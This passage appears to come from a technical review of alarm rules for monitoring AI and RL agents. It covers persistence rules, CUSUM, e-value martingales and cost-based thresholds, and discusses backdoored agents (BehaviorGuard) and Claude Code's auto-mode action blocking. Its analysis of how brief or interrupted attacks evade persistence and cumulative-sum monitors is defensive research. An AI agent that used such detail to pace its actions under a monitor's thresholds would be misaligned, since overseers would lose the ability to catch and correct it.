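Requiring a second flag removed 14 false alarms but lost seven detections. Requiring a third removed no more false alarms and lost another four detections. Recall fell faster than it would have if the verdicts were independent, possibly because some inconsistencies had only just begun. An agent of this kind can replan every 100 milliseconds, so waiting for a second flag delays the alarm by about a tenth of a second.

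That is a reason to choose L in units of time. *Identifying Slug Formation in Oil Well Pipelines* (2025) sets L to the duration of the shortest event worth reporting divided by the sampling interval, which delays each alarm by L − 1 intervals. The paper also describes an alternative with two thresholds, where the alarm starts when the score exceeds the higher one and ends only when it falls below the lower one. This keeps an alarm from repeatedly switching on and off, but it doesn't prevent the first false alarm.

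### BehaviorGuard

The fullest recent test of a persistence rule on reinforcement-learning agents comes from Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, a paper accepted at the conference IJCAI 2026. BehaviorGuard is meant for someone who has downloaded a finished agent that may contain a backdoor and can't afford to retrain it. It assumes access to clean runs, from which it learns the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the probability that the agent gives to each action. At every step it computes a drift score,

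drift = ½ · the sum over all actions of ((current probability − μ)/σ)².

If an agent normally fires with a mean probability of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a current probability of 0.45 is three standard deviations above the mean and adds 4.5 to the score. The means are taken over all situations, so a rare situation that calls for an unusual action could also score high.

BehaviorGuard uses this score in two ways. To judge a whole run, it combines the average drift with the share of steps whose drift value is rare in the run, and flags the run if the result exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs. To intervene during play, it compares each step's score with the 95th percentile of step scores in clean runs. Whenever the last five scores all exceed that threshold, it replaces the agent's action with probability one half. The replacement is the most common action at the same step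 number in clean runs, regardless of what is on the screen.

The correction worked well in all nine test environments. In Breakout, one of the four Atari games, the backdoor cut the average score from 445 to 33, and BehaviorGuard raised it to 518. In three simulated two-player contests, the backdoor cut win rates from 33–50% to 16–19%, and the correction raised them to 37–50%. Performance on two cooperative tasks also recovered almost completely. Surprisingly, choosing actions by step number can fully restore an agent's performance, but this may work only where games follow much the same course each time.

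Yu and colleagues also varied L in the Atari games. Small values triggered corrections too early, large values delayed them, and intermediate values gave the best recovery. This supports requiring some persistence, but it doesn't show how to choose L and the threshold together, because they varied only L and didn't report how often each setting raised a false alarm.

A second test varied the percentile. The table gives average game scores under attack.

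| Game | No defence | 95th percentile | 97th | 99th | 99.5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 33.1 | 508.9 | 517.8 | 502.5 | 508.4 |
| SpaceInvaders | 114.1 | 783.2 | 763.3 | 741.2 | 749.8 |
| Seaquest | 141.2 | 1,656.1 | 1,634.2 | 1,640.8 | 1,651.4 |
| Pong | 2.1 | 18.2 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 17.6 |

Changing the percentile changed the scores by at most about 5%, probably because the attacks pushed the drift far above even the 99.5th percentile. The false alarm rate must have changed much more, since with L = 5, moving from the 95th to the 99.5th percentile makes false alarms about 100,000 times rarer if exceedances are independent. Game scores don't measure the false alarm rate, and the clean scores listed beside these results come from the undefended agent, so they are the same at every percentile.

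In the main results, agents playing clean games scored about as well with BehaviorGuard switched on as without it. False alarms were therefore harmless in these games, but they could still have been common, because a false alarm only replaces some actions with typical ones. An operator whose alarm stops the agent or calls a person can't assume that false alarms are harmless. In a small inconsistency, the paper's headline Breakout score of 517.8 matches the 97th percentile, the best of the four, rather than the stated default of the 95th.

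Yu and colleagues report detection at a fixed false-alarm rate only for the two-player contests, using 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked runs of each. For these contests, they add a third term to the run score. This term measures how abruptly the density of the drift scores changes from one step to the next.

| Contest | Detection at 1% false alarms, full score | Without the density-change term | Density-change term alone |
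|---|---|---|---|
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 92% | 52% | 78% |
| Sumo-Humans | 88% | 45% | 72% |
| Run-To-Goal | 90% | 50% | 75% |

Here a better score nearly doubled detection without changing the false-alarm rate. Yu and colleagues explain that an opponent's moves make even a clean agent's drift vary widely, which hides the attack. The backdoor in these contests also makes the agent repeat a fixed strategy, so its drift scores in the sumo contest were unusually concentrated instead of unusually high. An upper threshold is poorly suited to detecting that pattern, however long the score must stay above it.

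These detection rates are for the score of a whole run, not for the five-in-a-row rule. The paper gives no false-alarm rate or detection delay for that rule.

### Brief and interrupted attacks

An attack that lasts fewer than L steps will rarely raise an alarm, however extreme its scores are. In the normal-score model with a mean time to false alarm of 1,000 steps, an attack that adds 2 to the score for five steps is caught 52% of the time with L = 1 and 67% of the time with L = 3. If the attack lasts only two steps, it is caught 26% of the time with L = 1 and almost never with L = 3.

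Whether the delay matters depends on how quickly an attack does damage. Guo and Huang's backdoored Atari agents needed at least seven bad steps in a row to lose, so a rule with L = 5 could still respond in time. AD3's rule in Pong requires anomalies in 90% of a 200-step window, so it needs about 180 steps to raise an alarm. Even L = 5 would be too slow for the language-model attack that delivers its program in four tool calls, if each call counts as a step.

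Interruptions are a separate problem, because each low score resets a count of consecutive exceedances and pulls down an average. Qian and colleagues tested Persist-3 on short segments of unfamiliar prompts placed between familiar ones. The detector caught 45% of the segments when they were 12 prompts long, the number each decision uses, and 8% when they were much shorter. Because each stream contained many of these shorter segments, it still raised an alarm during at least one of them in 61% of streams. Yu and colleagues likewise report that BehaviorGuard was more stable against attacks that cause sustained drift than against those with scattered abnormal actions, though it restored the score in all four Atari games even when the actions were scattered.

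Long windows can also cause false alarms when normal behaviour keeps changing. Persist-3 requires a single known method to explain the whole window, so a window that mixes two known methods may fit neither. Persist-3 raised a false alarm on 61% of streams that switched between known methods every five prompts, compared with 2.7% of streams that switched every 40.

A team can address both brief and sustained attacks by running two rules in parallel, a short one with a high threshold and a longer one with a lower threshold. In the same model, suppose one rule raises an alarm at a single score above the 99.95th percentile and the other at three in a row above about the 92nd. Each gives a false alarm every 2,000 steps on average, and together they give one about every 1,000. The pair takes 4.5 steps to detect an attack that adds 2, which is faster than any single rule in the earlier table, and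 1.3 steps to detect one that adds 4, which is almost as fast as the best of them. For an attack that adds only 1, it needs 27 steps, slightly more than L = 3 alone. A cumulative sum (CUSUM), which adds up small excesses over time, is another option against attacks that weak.

The monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) records a robot policy's internal features over windows of 4, 16 and 64 frames and raises an alarm after three frames in a row above one threshold. For a policy whose frames each span ten robot steps, the windows shrink to 1, 4 and 16 frames, but the alarm still requires three frames in a row, which now cover 30 steps. The threshold is set to raise false alarms on 5% of the successful runs used for fitting, so the rate on new runs may be higher.

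## When does accumulating scores over time beat a fixed threshold?

A persistence rule counts exceedances but ignores how far each score lies above the threshold. A cumulative sum (CUSUM), which Page introduced in 1954 for inspecting factory output, uses that information too. At each step t it takes the anomaly score s_t and computes

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + s_t − μ − k), starting from S_0 = 0.

Here μ is the average score on normal runs, and k is a small allowance called the slack. The alarm sounds when S_t exceeds a threshold h.

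On normal steps the sum changes by −k on average, so it keeps returning to zero. It climbs once an attack raises the average score by more than k. Without the reset at zero, the sum would keep falling during normal operation, and during an attack it would have to reverse that whole decline before it could trigger an alarm.

The table applies this to the ten-step run from the first section, with μ = 0.35, k = 0.10 and h = 0.50.

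| Step | Anomaly score | Score − 0.45 | Sum | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | −0.24 | 0 | |
| 2 | 0.34 | −0.11 | 0 | |
| 3 | 0.72 | +0.27 | 0.27 | |
| 4 | 0.30 | −0.15 | 0.12 | |
| 5 | 0.26 | −0.19 | 0 | |
| 6 (attack begins) | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | |
| 7 | 0.68 | +0.23 | 0.23 | |
| 8 | 0.77 | +0.32 | 0.55 | raised |
| 9 | 0.83 | +0.38 | 0.93 | continues |
| 10 | 0.80 | +0.35 | 1.28 | continues |

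The harmless spike at step 3 raises the sum to 0.27, and two ordinary steps bring it back to zero. The alarm sounds at step 8, one step earlier than under the three-of-four persistence rule. A fixed threshold of 0.75 would have done equally well on these ten scores, so this trace only illustrates how accumulation works, and its advantage appears in average performance.

### The delay formula and its conditions

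The theory replaces s_t − μ − k with the log-likelihood ratio ln(g(s_t)/f(s_t)), where f and g are the densities of normal and attacked scores. If normal scores follow a standard normal distribution and an attack adds 2 to each score, the ratio is 2(s_t − 1). This gives the same alarms as the simple version with a slack of k = 1, half the shift.

Lorden showed in 1971 that this CUSUM is nearly optimal when false alarms are rare, and Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal. No other rule with at least the same mean time to false alarm has a shorter worst-case average detection delay. The worst case covers every time the attack could begin and every sequence of scores that could precede it. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) applies the result to self-driving cars. The classical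 theorem requires independent scores, known densities f and g, and an attack that continues once it begins.

According to Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection*, Lorden also showed how to choose the threshold. Setting it to the logarithm of the desired mean time to false alarm guarantees at least that mean time. They credit Lai with the matching approximation for the delay,

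delay ≈ ln(mean time to false alarm) / D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the attacked scores from the normal ones. Each attacked step adds D to the sum on average, so dividing the threshold by D gives the number of steps needed. For an attack that adds 2, D is 2²/2 = 2. With a mean time to false alarm of 1,000 steps, the delay is 6.9/2, or about 3.5 steps.

The guaranteed threshold is higher than necessary. In this example, a threshold of 6.9 gives a false alarm only about every 4,900 steps, with a delay of about 4.2 steps. Lowering it to 5.3 shortens the mean time to false alarm to 1,000 steps and the delay to about 3.4.

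The next table compares CUSUM with two of the fixed-threshold rules from the previous section. Every rule has a mean time to false alarm of 1,000 steps, and each entry is the average number of attacked steps up to and including the alarm.

| Rule | Attack adds 1 | Adds 2 | Adds 3 | Adds 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exceedance | 55 | 7.3 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Three exceedances in a row | 25 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
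| CUSUM, slack 0.5 | 10.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| CUSUM, slack 1 | 15 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

CUSUM helps most against weak attacks that last, and its advantage grows as the team demands fewer false alarms. Raising the mean time to false alarm to 10,000 steps increases the time a single-exceedance rule takes to detect an attack that adds 2 to the score from 7.3 to 23 steps. CUSUM's detection time increases only from 3.4 to 4.6 steps, because its delay grows with the logarithm of the mean time to false alarm.

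A fixed threshold is better at catching an extreme attack that lasts one step. With a slack of 1, a CUSUM at zero raises an alarm immediately only if the score exceeds 3.67, while the fixed threshold is 3.09. If the attack adds 4 to the score for one step, CUSUM catches it about 63% of the time and the fixed threshold about 82%.

### When the attack's scores are unknown

An operator can estimate f from normal runs but usually has no data for g, so the slack amounts to a guess about the smallest attack worth detecting. Guessing too small delays detection only slightly. In the table, a slack of 0.5 suits an attack that adds 1 to the average score, and it detects an attack that adds 2 only 0.7 steps later than the ideal slack would. If the guess is so large that the slack exceeds the attack's effect on the average score, the sum drifts downward even during the attack, and any alarm is due to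 chance.

In an example from Guo and colleagues, prediction errors rise by 2.5 units. A CUSUM designed for a shift of 1 detects the change, but versions designed for shifts of 5 and 10 do not. This matches the theory for normally distributed scores, where a design shift of 5 implies a slack of 2.5, which cancels the whole increase. Guo and colleagues prove that designing for the smallest relevant shift is asymptotically optimal in the worst case, provided the attack shifts the scores by at least that much without changing the shape of their distribution.

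Their data also show how weak the evidence per step can be. For one model that predicts the paths of nearby vehicles, the divergence between errors on disturbed and ordinary scenes was 0.20 per step. A mean time to false alarm of 1,000 steps would mean a delay of about 34 steps by the delay formula. Replacing the true g with a normal distribution of the same mean and variance loses 0.04 per step and lengthens the delay to about 43 steps.

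That substitution leaves the false-alarm guarantee intact, because the guarantee depends only on f being correct. Approximating f in the same way made the average change on an ordinary step just −0.05, so the sum had little tendency to return to zero. In that case the logarithmic threshold no longer guarantees anything, and the team has to set its threshold from calibration runs.

### Two kinds of normal behaviour

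A single f also fits poorly when an agent alternates between easy and hard situations. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) reports that prediction errors fell into a low-error and a high-error mode on all three driving datasets examined. The low-error mode accounted for 58% to 94% of the errors, depending on the dataset and prediction model.

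The mode-aware CUSUM keeps a separate sum and threshold for each mode. At each step, it uses the current error to estimate which mode is more likely and updates only that mode's sum. It also adjusts that mode's threshold to the recent variability of the mode's errors. The simulation below compares it with an ordinary CUSUM that uses one distribution for all modes. The times to false alarm are approximate because they were calculated from rounded logarithms.

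| How the normal mode changes | Delay, ordinary | Delay, mode-aware | Mean time to false alarm, ordinary | Mean time to false alarm, mode-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly ever | 12.3 | 11.8 | 2,800 | 3,000 |
| Depends on the previous mode | 18.7 | 11.2 | 1,200 | 2,200 |
| Arbitrary pattern | 17.2 | 12.0 | 1,300 | 2,500 |
| Independently at each step | 13.8 | 12.9 | 1,800 | 2,600 |

The gain is large in the two middle rows, which Guo and Su consider closest to real driving. For the last row, the paper reports a 14.6% improvement in delay, but its own numbers work out to 6.5%.

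In the same paper, not knowing g increased the average delay from 8.2 steps to 9.1 when only its mean and variance were known, and to 12.4 with only an assumed minimum shift. The false-alarm rate stayed between 0.034 and 0.036 throughout, as expected when the threshold doesn't depend on the attack. These rates are hard to reconcile with the first comparison, though. By the paper's definition, a rate of 0.034 means a false alarm about every 29 steps, so either the settings or the units must differ.

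The method infers the mode from the same error that it then tests, so it could misclassify an attack as an ordinary difficult scene if the attack raises a low error to the usual level of the high-error mode. The attacks in the reported tests were adversarial changes to vehicle paths, but they weren't designed to exploit the mode estimate.

### When successive scores depend on each other

Dependence between scores affects CUSUM more than it affects a fixed threshold, because CUSUM adds up bursts of harmless high scores. With a slack of 1 and a threshold of 2.67, three scores in a row that total more than 5.67 always trigger an alarm. For independent standard normal scores, any given three in a row exceed that total with probability 0.05%. If each score has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, the probability is 0.8%, about fifteen times as high.

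The principled remedy is to score each step by how surprising it is given the steps before it. Alegre and colleagues do this for reinforcement learning by comparing the probability of the next state and reward, given the current state and action, under the old environment and a changed one. *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (Chen, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes Lai's 1998 extension of the theory to correlated sequences. The delay is still the logarithm of the mean time to false alarm divided by the average evidence per step, but correlation reduces that evidence. With the correlation of 0.5, an attack that adds 2 contributes 0.67 of evidence per step instead of 2, so the approximate delay rises from 3.5 steps to about 10. The real delay would be somewhat shorter because the jump at the start of the attack is itself strong evidence.

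Chen and colleagues point out that the amount of evidence from each step also depends on what the agent does. In their inventory example, a policy that always keeps the store full reveals a change in demand fastest, although it isn't the most profitable. The same attack could therefore take longer to detect on one task than on another.

The transition probabilities are rarely available in practice. When they are not, Chen and colleagues apply the simple CUSUM to the agent's reward, with a slack equal to a chosen multiple of the reward's standard deviation. If reward could move in either direction, they run two sums, one for increases and one for decreases. For an anomaly score, a team can instead calibrate the threshold h on the highest value the sum reaches in each run.

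### DEXTER+C

Nasvytis and colleagues used this kind of calibration in 2024. Their detector, DEXTER, computes statistics such as autocorrelation from the last ten observations. It scores them with isolation forests, which measure how few random splits separate a window from the others. DEXTER+C adds a CUSUM. It estimates the average score from half of the held-out normal data and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the run maxima in the other half.

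The printed algorithm doesn't quite achieve this. It calibrates the threshold on a plain sum but deploys a sum that resets at zero. The deployed sum is never lower than the plain one, and it is higher once the plain sum has dropped below zero, so the threshold is too low. In theory, for long runs of independent scores, a 1% target false-alarm rate becomes about 2%, and a 5% target becomes about 10%. Anyone who reuses DEXTER+C should check which version the public code implements.

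The algorithm also has no slack, so on normal runs the sum doesn't tend to return to zero and can drift high by chance. Suppose scores are independent and standard normal, runs last 200 steps and the target is 1%. Without slack, the printed calibration gives a threshold of about 36, and an attack that adds 2 to each score takes about 18 steps to raise the sum from zero to that level. With a slack of 1, the threshold is about 4.2 and the delay is about 5 steps. Omitting the slack helps against very weak attacks. If an attack adds 0.5 to each score, the delay is about 72 steps without slack and roughly 400 with it.

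Nasvytis and colleagues compared DEXTER+C with PEDM+C, which applies the same CUSUM to the error in predicting the next state. In most tests, they kept the amount of noise constant but switched to the dependent noise described in the first section, or to a version in which each value depends on the one two steps back. Runs lasted about 200 steps, and a run without an alarm counted as the full length. The selection below covers a pole balanced on a cart (Cartpole), a two-link pendulum (Acrobot) and a robot arm (Reacher).

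| Setting | Detection time, PEDM+C | Detection time, DEXTER+C |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, strong noise in observations, one-step dependence | 199.1 | 14.9 |
| Acrobot, strong noise in observations, one-step dependence | 177.2 | 8.0 |
| Reacher, light noise in observations, one-step dependence | 21.3 | 60.9 |
| Reacher, medium noise in observations, two-step dependence | 193.6 | 197.1 |
| Reacher, medium noise in the state, one-step dependence | 201.0 | 193.6 |
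| Cartpole, severe external force, no noise pattern | 1.1 | 200.0 |
| Reacher, severe external force, no noise pattern | 200.8 | 55.2 |

DEXTER+C was faster than PEDM+C in 27 of the 32 settings with dependent noise. Both detectors nearly always failed in four of the Reacher settings, including the two in the table. On older tests with severe faults in Cartpole, PEDM+C needed only one to three steps, while DEXTER+C needed at least 50.

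In the last row, the prediction error ranked steps with an AUC of 0.98 but hardly ever raised an alarm in time, probably because its sum was also high on a few calibration runs, which would have raised the threshold.

The result tables do not include measured false-alarm rates, which makes some of the detection times hard to interpret. In all ten settings with minor faults of the older kinds, DEXTER+C took between 42 and 54 steps to detect the fault, whether it affected the agent's actions, its body mass or an external force. Such similar times for different faults could mean that the sum was rising for some reason other than the fault. A false-alarm rate on normal runs would have shown whether it was.

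Later detectors outperform DEXTER, according to their developers. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reports matching or beating contemporary detectors with only two statistics and about a 600th of the computation. One statistic is the mean over a run, which is another simple way to accumulate evidence.

### The cost of an uncalibrated sum

An earlier test, *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021), did report false alarms. Danesh and Fern injected eight kinds of fault into seven simulated environments and scored each step by the error in predicting the observations. They turned the scores into alarms using a CUSUM with a threshold of 0.01 and a slack of 0.0018, and calibrated neither value on normal runs.

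Averaged over groups of faults, the delays were short, between 2.6 and 10.5 steps. But the detectors raised alarms on 7% to 20% of normal steps. Danesh and Fern call these rates far too high for practical use. They expect tuning the CUSUM to help somewhat, but think that solving the problem will require fundamentally different approaches.

The paper's results suggest that tuning could help more than that in some cases. For sensor faults in Acrobot, the best prediction model had an AUC of 100%, so within each run some threshold separated all the faulty steps from the normal ones. The CUSUM still gave false alarms on 9% of normal steps, which must be largely due to its settings.

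Some of the delays are also short largely because the detectors raise so many false alarms. The weakest prediction model took 8.9 steps to detect changes in Cartpole's physics and raised alarms on 20% of normal steps. A detector that raised alarms at random on 20% of steps would take only five steps on average.

CUSUM did badly again in the spacecraft-landing tests by Mittag and colleagues. The error in predicting the next state was best at separating the gradually growing fault from normal steps, with an AUC of 0.869, although they had expected that fault to suit a cumulative sum. Over all nine faults, CUSUM ranked steps no better than guessing, and catching 95% of the faulty steps would have meant flagging 81% of the normal ones.

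Changes in the scores of normal runs may partly explain this result. If normal scores rise late in a run while μ stays constant, the sum accumulates the rise as if it were an attack, and variation between runs can hide the effect of a real fault. Using a reference average for each step would reduce this problem. AUC is also a poor fit for CUSUM, which is meant to time an alarm rather than rank individual steps. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that accumulation is always better for detecting a sustained fault.

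### Alarms that remain valid at any time

CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur on average, but it will raise one if the agent runs long enough. Test martingales can limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

Test martingales are built from e-values, which are never negative and average at most 1 on normal behaviour. The likelihood ratio g(s)/f(s) is an example, because its average under f is the total area under g, which is 1. A test martingale starts at 1 and is multiplied by a new e-value at each step. Each e-value must average at most 1 given everything that came before. The product then behaves like the capital of a gambler who bets against normal behaviour at fair or unfavourable odds.

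The probability that this capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality, 1939). To see why, suppose the gambler stops when the capital first reaches 1/α, which happens with probability p. The average capital is then at least p/α. No stopping rule can raise the average above the initial 1, so p is at most α.

With α = 1%, the detector raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100, and the chance of a false alarm at any step of the run is at most 1% in total. This guarantee is called "valid at any time" because it holds even if the operator checks after every step and doesn't decide in advance how long the run will last.

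The drawback is a longer delay when the attack starts late. In the example where an attack adds 2, each normal step lowers the logarithm of the capital by 2 on average, and each attacked step raises it by 2. After 100 normal steps, it takes about 100 attacked steps just to bring the capital back to 1.

CUSUM avoids this by allowing a fresh start at every step. Its statistic S is the largest sum of log-likelihood ratios over all possible starting steps, so e^S is the capital of the richest gambler among those who started at each earlier step. Ville's bound no longer applies because this gambler is picked afterwards, but a similar argument gives Lorden's guarantee. Suppose a new gambler joins at every step with a capital of 1. Without an anomaly, the gamblers' total capital grows by at most 1 per step on average, so its average at the time of the alarm is no more than the mean number of steps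 taken. At least one gambler has 1/α or more when the alarm is raised, so the mean time to false alarm is at least 1/α. The proof requires e-values that are valid given the past, but the scores need not be independent.

A team can restore the stronger bound by dividing the initial capital of 1 among the possible starting steps. In a run of 1,000 steps, each start gets a thousandth, and an attack that adds 2 takes about (ln 100 + ln 1,000)/2, or 5.8, steps to detect. A CUSUM that allows false alarms on 1% of such runs has the same approximate delay. If the run has no fixed end, the shares must shrink for later starts, for instance to 1/(k(k + 1)) for step k. The same attack starting at step 1,000 then takes about 9.2 steps to detect.

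When f and g are unknown, the conformal p-values from the section on percentile thresholds can be converted into e-values. One choice is 1/(2√p), which averages 1 when p is uniform between 0 and 1. It equals 5 at p = 0.01 and 0.5 at p = 1. For an attack that adds 2, e-values computed from exact p-values would raise the logarithm of the capital by about 1.4 per step, compared with 2 when f and g are known. By the delay formula, a CUSUM built from these e-values with a threshold of ln 1,000 would therefore take about 4.9 steps instead of 3.5.

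Each p-value must also be valid given the earlier ones, which generally fails for successive steps of the same run. For an agent, the method is easier to justify with one p-value per run, used to detect that something has been wrong since a certain run. Each new run's p-value should come from its rank among all the runs so far, because p-values that share one fixed calibration set share its errors. After 99 normal runs, the smallest possible p-value for the next run is 1/100, which multiplies the capital by at most 5. Even if the capital then stood at 1, it would take three extreme runs in a row to reach 100.

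## Which combination of threshold and persistence suits a given deployment?

The rarer attacks are, the lower the false-alarm rate must be to keep the same share of alarms real. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 is under attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks with false alarms on 1% of normal runs. In a million runs, it raises 90 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about 0.9% of its alarms are real. Catching every attack would raise that share only to 1%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009% per run. Setting a threshold for that rate without extrapolation requires about 11,100 calibration runs under the order-statistic rule.

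Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this arithmetic to computer networks. Each day, its hypothetical site logs a million records and has two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% would reduce that share to 58%, but keeping perfect detection and raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 would reduce it to about 2%.

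Detectors were slow to approach that standard. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most still had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, and a few had rates as low as 1 in 1,000.

### Testing Axelsson's assumptions

Axelsson's arithmetic is sound, but his conclusion depends on three inputs that he partly guessed. One is the amount of evidence an attack leaves, which he assumed was ten records per intrusion, though he conceded that someone using a stolen identity might leave many more. An agent's run can also supply many steps of evidence. If an attack raises each of 25 independent, normally distributed scores by one standard deviation, their average rises by five of its own standard deviations. A threshold on that average can catch about 89% of attacks with false alarms on 0.009% of runs. A detector can therefore reach the required rate for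 sustained attacks, though dependence between steps makes this harder.

The frequency of attacks is another guess. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) uses a rate of 43 intrusions in 660,000 network sessions, about three times Axelsson's. But those figures come from a 1998 test with simulated traffic, so the organisers chose how many attacks to include.

Axelsson also assumed that operators would stop trusting a detector if half its alarms were false. He based this on studies of industrial plants, because no one had run such experiments in computer security. More direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask its user to approve each command. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, each session included one prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers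 rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the prompt appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

These were routine permission prompts, and people may look harder at something labelled as an alarm. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for an automated alternative. Still, the results are evidence against a common answer to the base-rate problem. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports far more false positives than expected in a search for malicious commands, and recommends having analysts sift through them rather than risk missing attacks, which works only if the analysts keep paying attention.

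### The cost rule

A team that can put a price on both errors doesn't need a target for the share of real alarms. Let π be the share of runs under attack, and let f(s) and g(s) be the densities of normal and attacked runs at score s. Among runs with that score, attacked and normal ones occur in the proportion πg(s) to (1 − π)f(s). An alarm costs C_F for each normal run, and silence costs C_M for each attacked one. The alarm is therefore cheaper when C_M · π · g(s) exceeds C_F · (1 − π) · f(s), or

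g(s)/f(s) > C_F(1 − π) / (C_M π).

This version assumes that correct decisions have zero loss. *Fundamental Laws of Binary Classification* (2022) gives the general form, which subtracts the loss for each correct decision from the loss for the corresponding error.

In the following table, each run has one normally distributed score, an attack adds 3 to it, and 1 run in 10,000 is under attack.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Likelihood ratio needed | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Alarms that are real |
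|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,999 | 4.57 | 0.0002% | 6% | 70% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.04 | 0.12% | 49% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.27 | 1.2% | 77% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.50 | 6.7% | 93% | 0.1% |

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is one at which only about 1 alarm in 150 is real. This assumes that operators investigate every alarm with equal care. Axelsson would call such a detector useless, and he would be right if the operators had stopped investigating its alarms.

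It is easy to count the attack frequency twice when a detector outputs a probability of attack instead of a likelihood ratio. If that probability already reflects how rare attacks are, the rule is to raise an alarm above C_F/(C_F + C_M), which is 0.09 when a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The cutoff should include the frequency only if the probability was calculated as if normal and attacked cases were equally common. *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks* (2026) discloses that its code used the second kind of cutoff, 0.66 when 5% of cases are attacks, although earlier versions had described the first. None of its reported results depend on the threshold, but the difference would be large in a deployed detector.

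### Why the inputs are seldom known

The rule needs g, π and the two costs. An operator usually has no scores from real attacks, and *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) notes that the frequency of unknown attacks may have to be estimated.

Costs are hard to obtain too. Ulvila and Gaffney count the responder's time and the slower service during an investigation as costs of a false alarm, and the damage and repairs as costs of a miss. They report that companies rarely share such figures and recommend that each organisation work out its own.

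Rough estimates may be enough to decide whether a detector is worth using. Ulvila and Gaffney studied one detector under the assumption that a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm. They found that responding to its alarms was the cheapest policy when the intrusion rate was between about 1 in 15 million sessions and 1 in 140. At lower rates it was cheaper to ignore every alarm, and at higher rates it was cheaper to treat every session as an attack. The best threshold changed within that range, however. At a rate of 43 intrusions in 660,000 sessions, the strictest of the detector's five settings would have cost about 40% more than the best one.

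A single cost for a miss also ignores how long an attack continues before the alarm. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) adds the damage done before detection to the cost of false alarms. It assumes that the attacker knows the threshold and starts at the worst time. In its example of a water network over 24 hours, damage is proportional to demand. With a false alarm costing 8 units, the best fixed threshold gives a detection delay of six hours and a total loss of 182. Letting the threshold vary, at a cost of 10 per change, reduces the loss to 139. The detector is then very sensitive around midday, when demand is high, and nearly off in the morning.

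The same idea suits an agent that can read files for most of a run but can send payments only near the end. However, Ghafouri and colleagues' loss formula assumes that an attack is certain, which is why the best fixed threshold, by their figures, raises false alarms in about 43% of hours. If an attack came on only one day in a hundred, that threshold would lose 83 a day to false alarms to limit expected damage to about 1, and the least sensitive setting would lose less than a tenth as much.

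### A budget of alarms

The usual alternative is to start with how many alarms reviewers can handle. If an agent completes 2,000 runs a day and reviewers have time for ten alarms, the false-alarm rate can be at most 0.5% per run. The team can set a threshold that meets this limit using only normal runs.

A budget still implies a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and that judgement is worth checking. In the model behind the table above, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% is optimal if a miss is about 400 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss could be a million times as bad, the team should hire more reviewers or find a cheaper way to check alarms.

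The budget is also only an average. With an average of ten independent false alarms a day, about one day in twenty will have more than 15. Doubling the number of runs also doubles the number of alarms, unless the team raises the threshold. Reviewing the ten highest-scoring runs each day would keep the workload constant, but the ranking is complete only at the end of the day, which is too late to stop an attack.

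### How the response changes the acceptable error rate

Logging a suspicious run takes almost no resources, so a team can log 10% of all runs and look at them only after something has gone wrong. Logging alone prevents no harm. A team can also accept many false alarms if each one only triggers an automated second check, which takes some computing time.

When the system responds to an alarm by correcting the agent's action, the acceptable alarm rate depends on how good the correction is. Boddupalli, Rao and Ray (2021), in *Resilient Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning*, studied cars that follow each other closely by exchanging messages about acceleration. When a message looks anomalous, the car ignores it and computes its acceleration from its own sensors. A separate check accounts for the car in front stopping suddenly. If no efficient action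 is safe, the car falls back to ordinary cruise control, with a gap of 1.2 seconds instead of 0.55. A false alarm therefore uses some extra road space but doesn't reduce safety, so Boddupalli and colleagues can set the threshold low enough to catch any anomaly with a perceptible effect on the car. The design depends on their assumption that the attacker can't corrupt the car's own sensors.

When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives an instruction to find a safer way. Auto mode uses a language model to check each action against written rules, so it is not an anomaly detector, but its false alarms accumulate over a run in the same way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that auto mode blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. If blocks are independent, a run with 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one false block. Ending the run at each block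 would make the agent unusable for long tasks, whereas blocking only the action usually leads to one retry.

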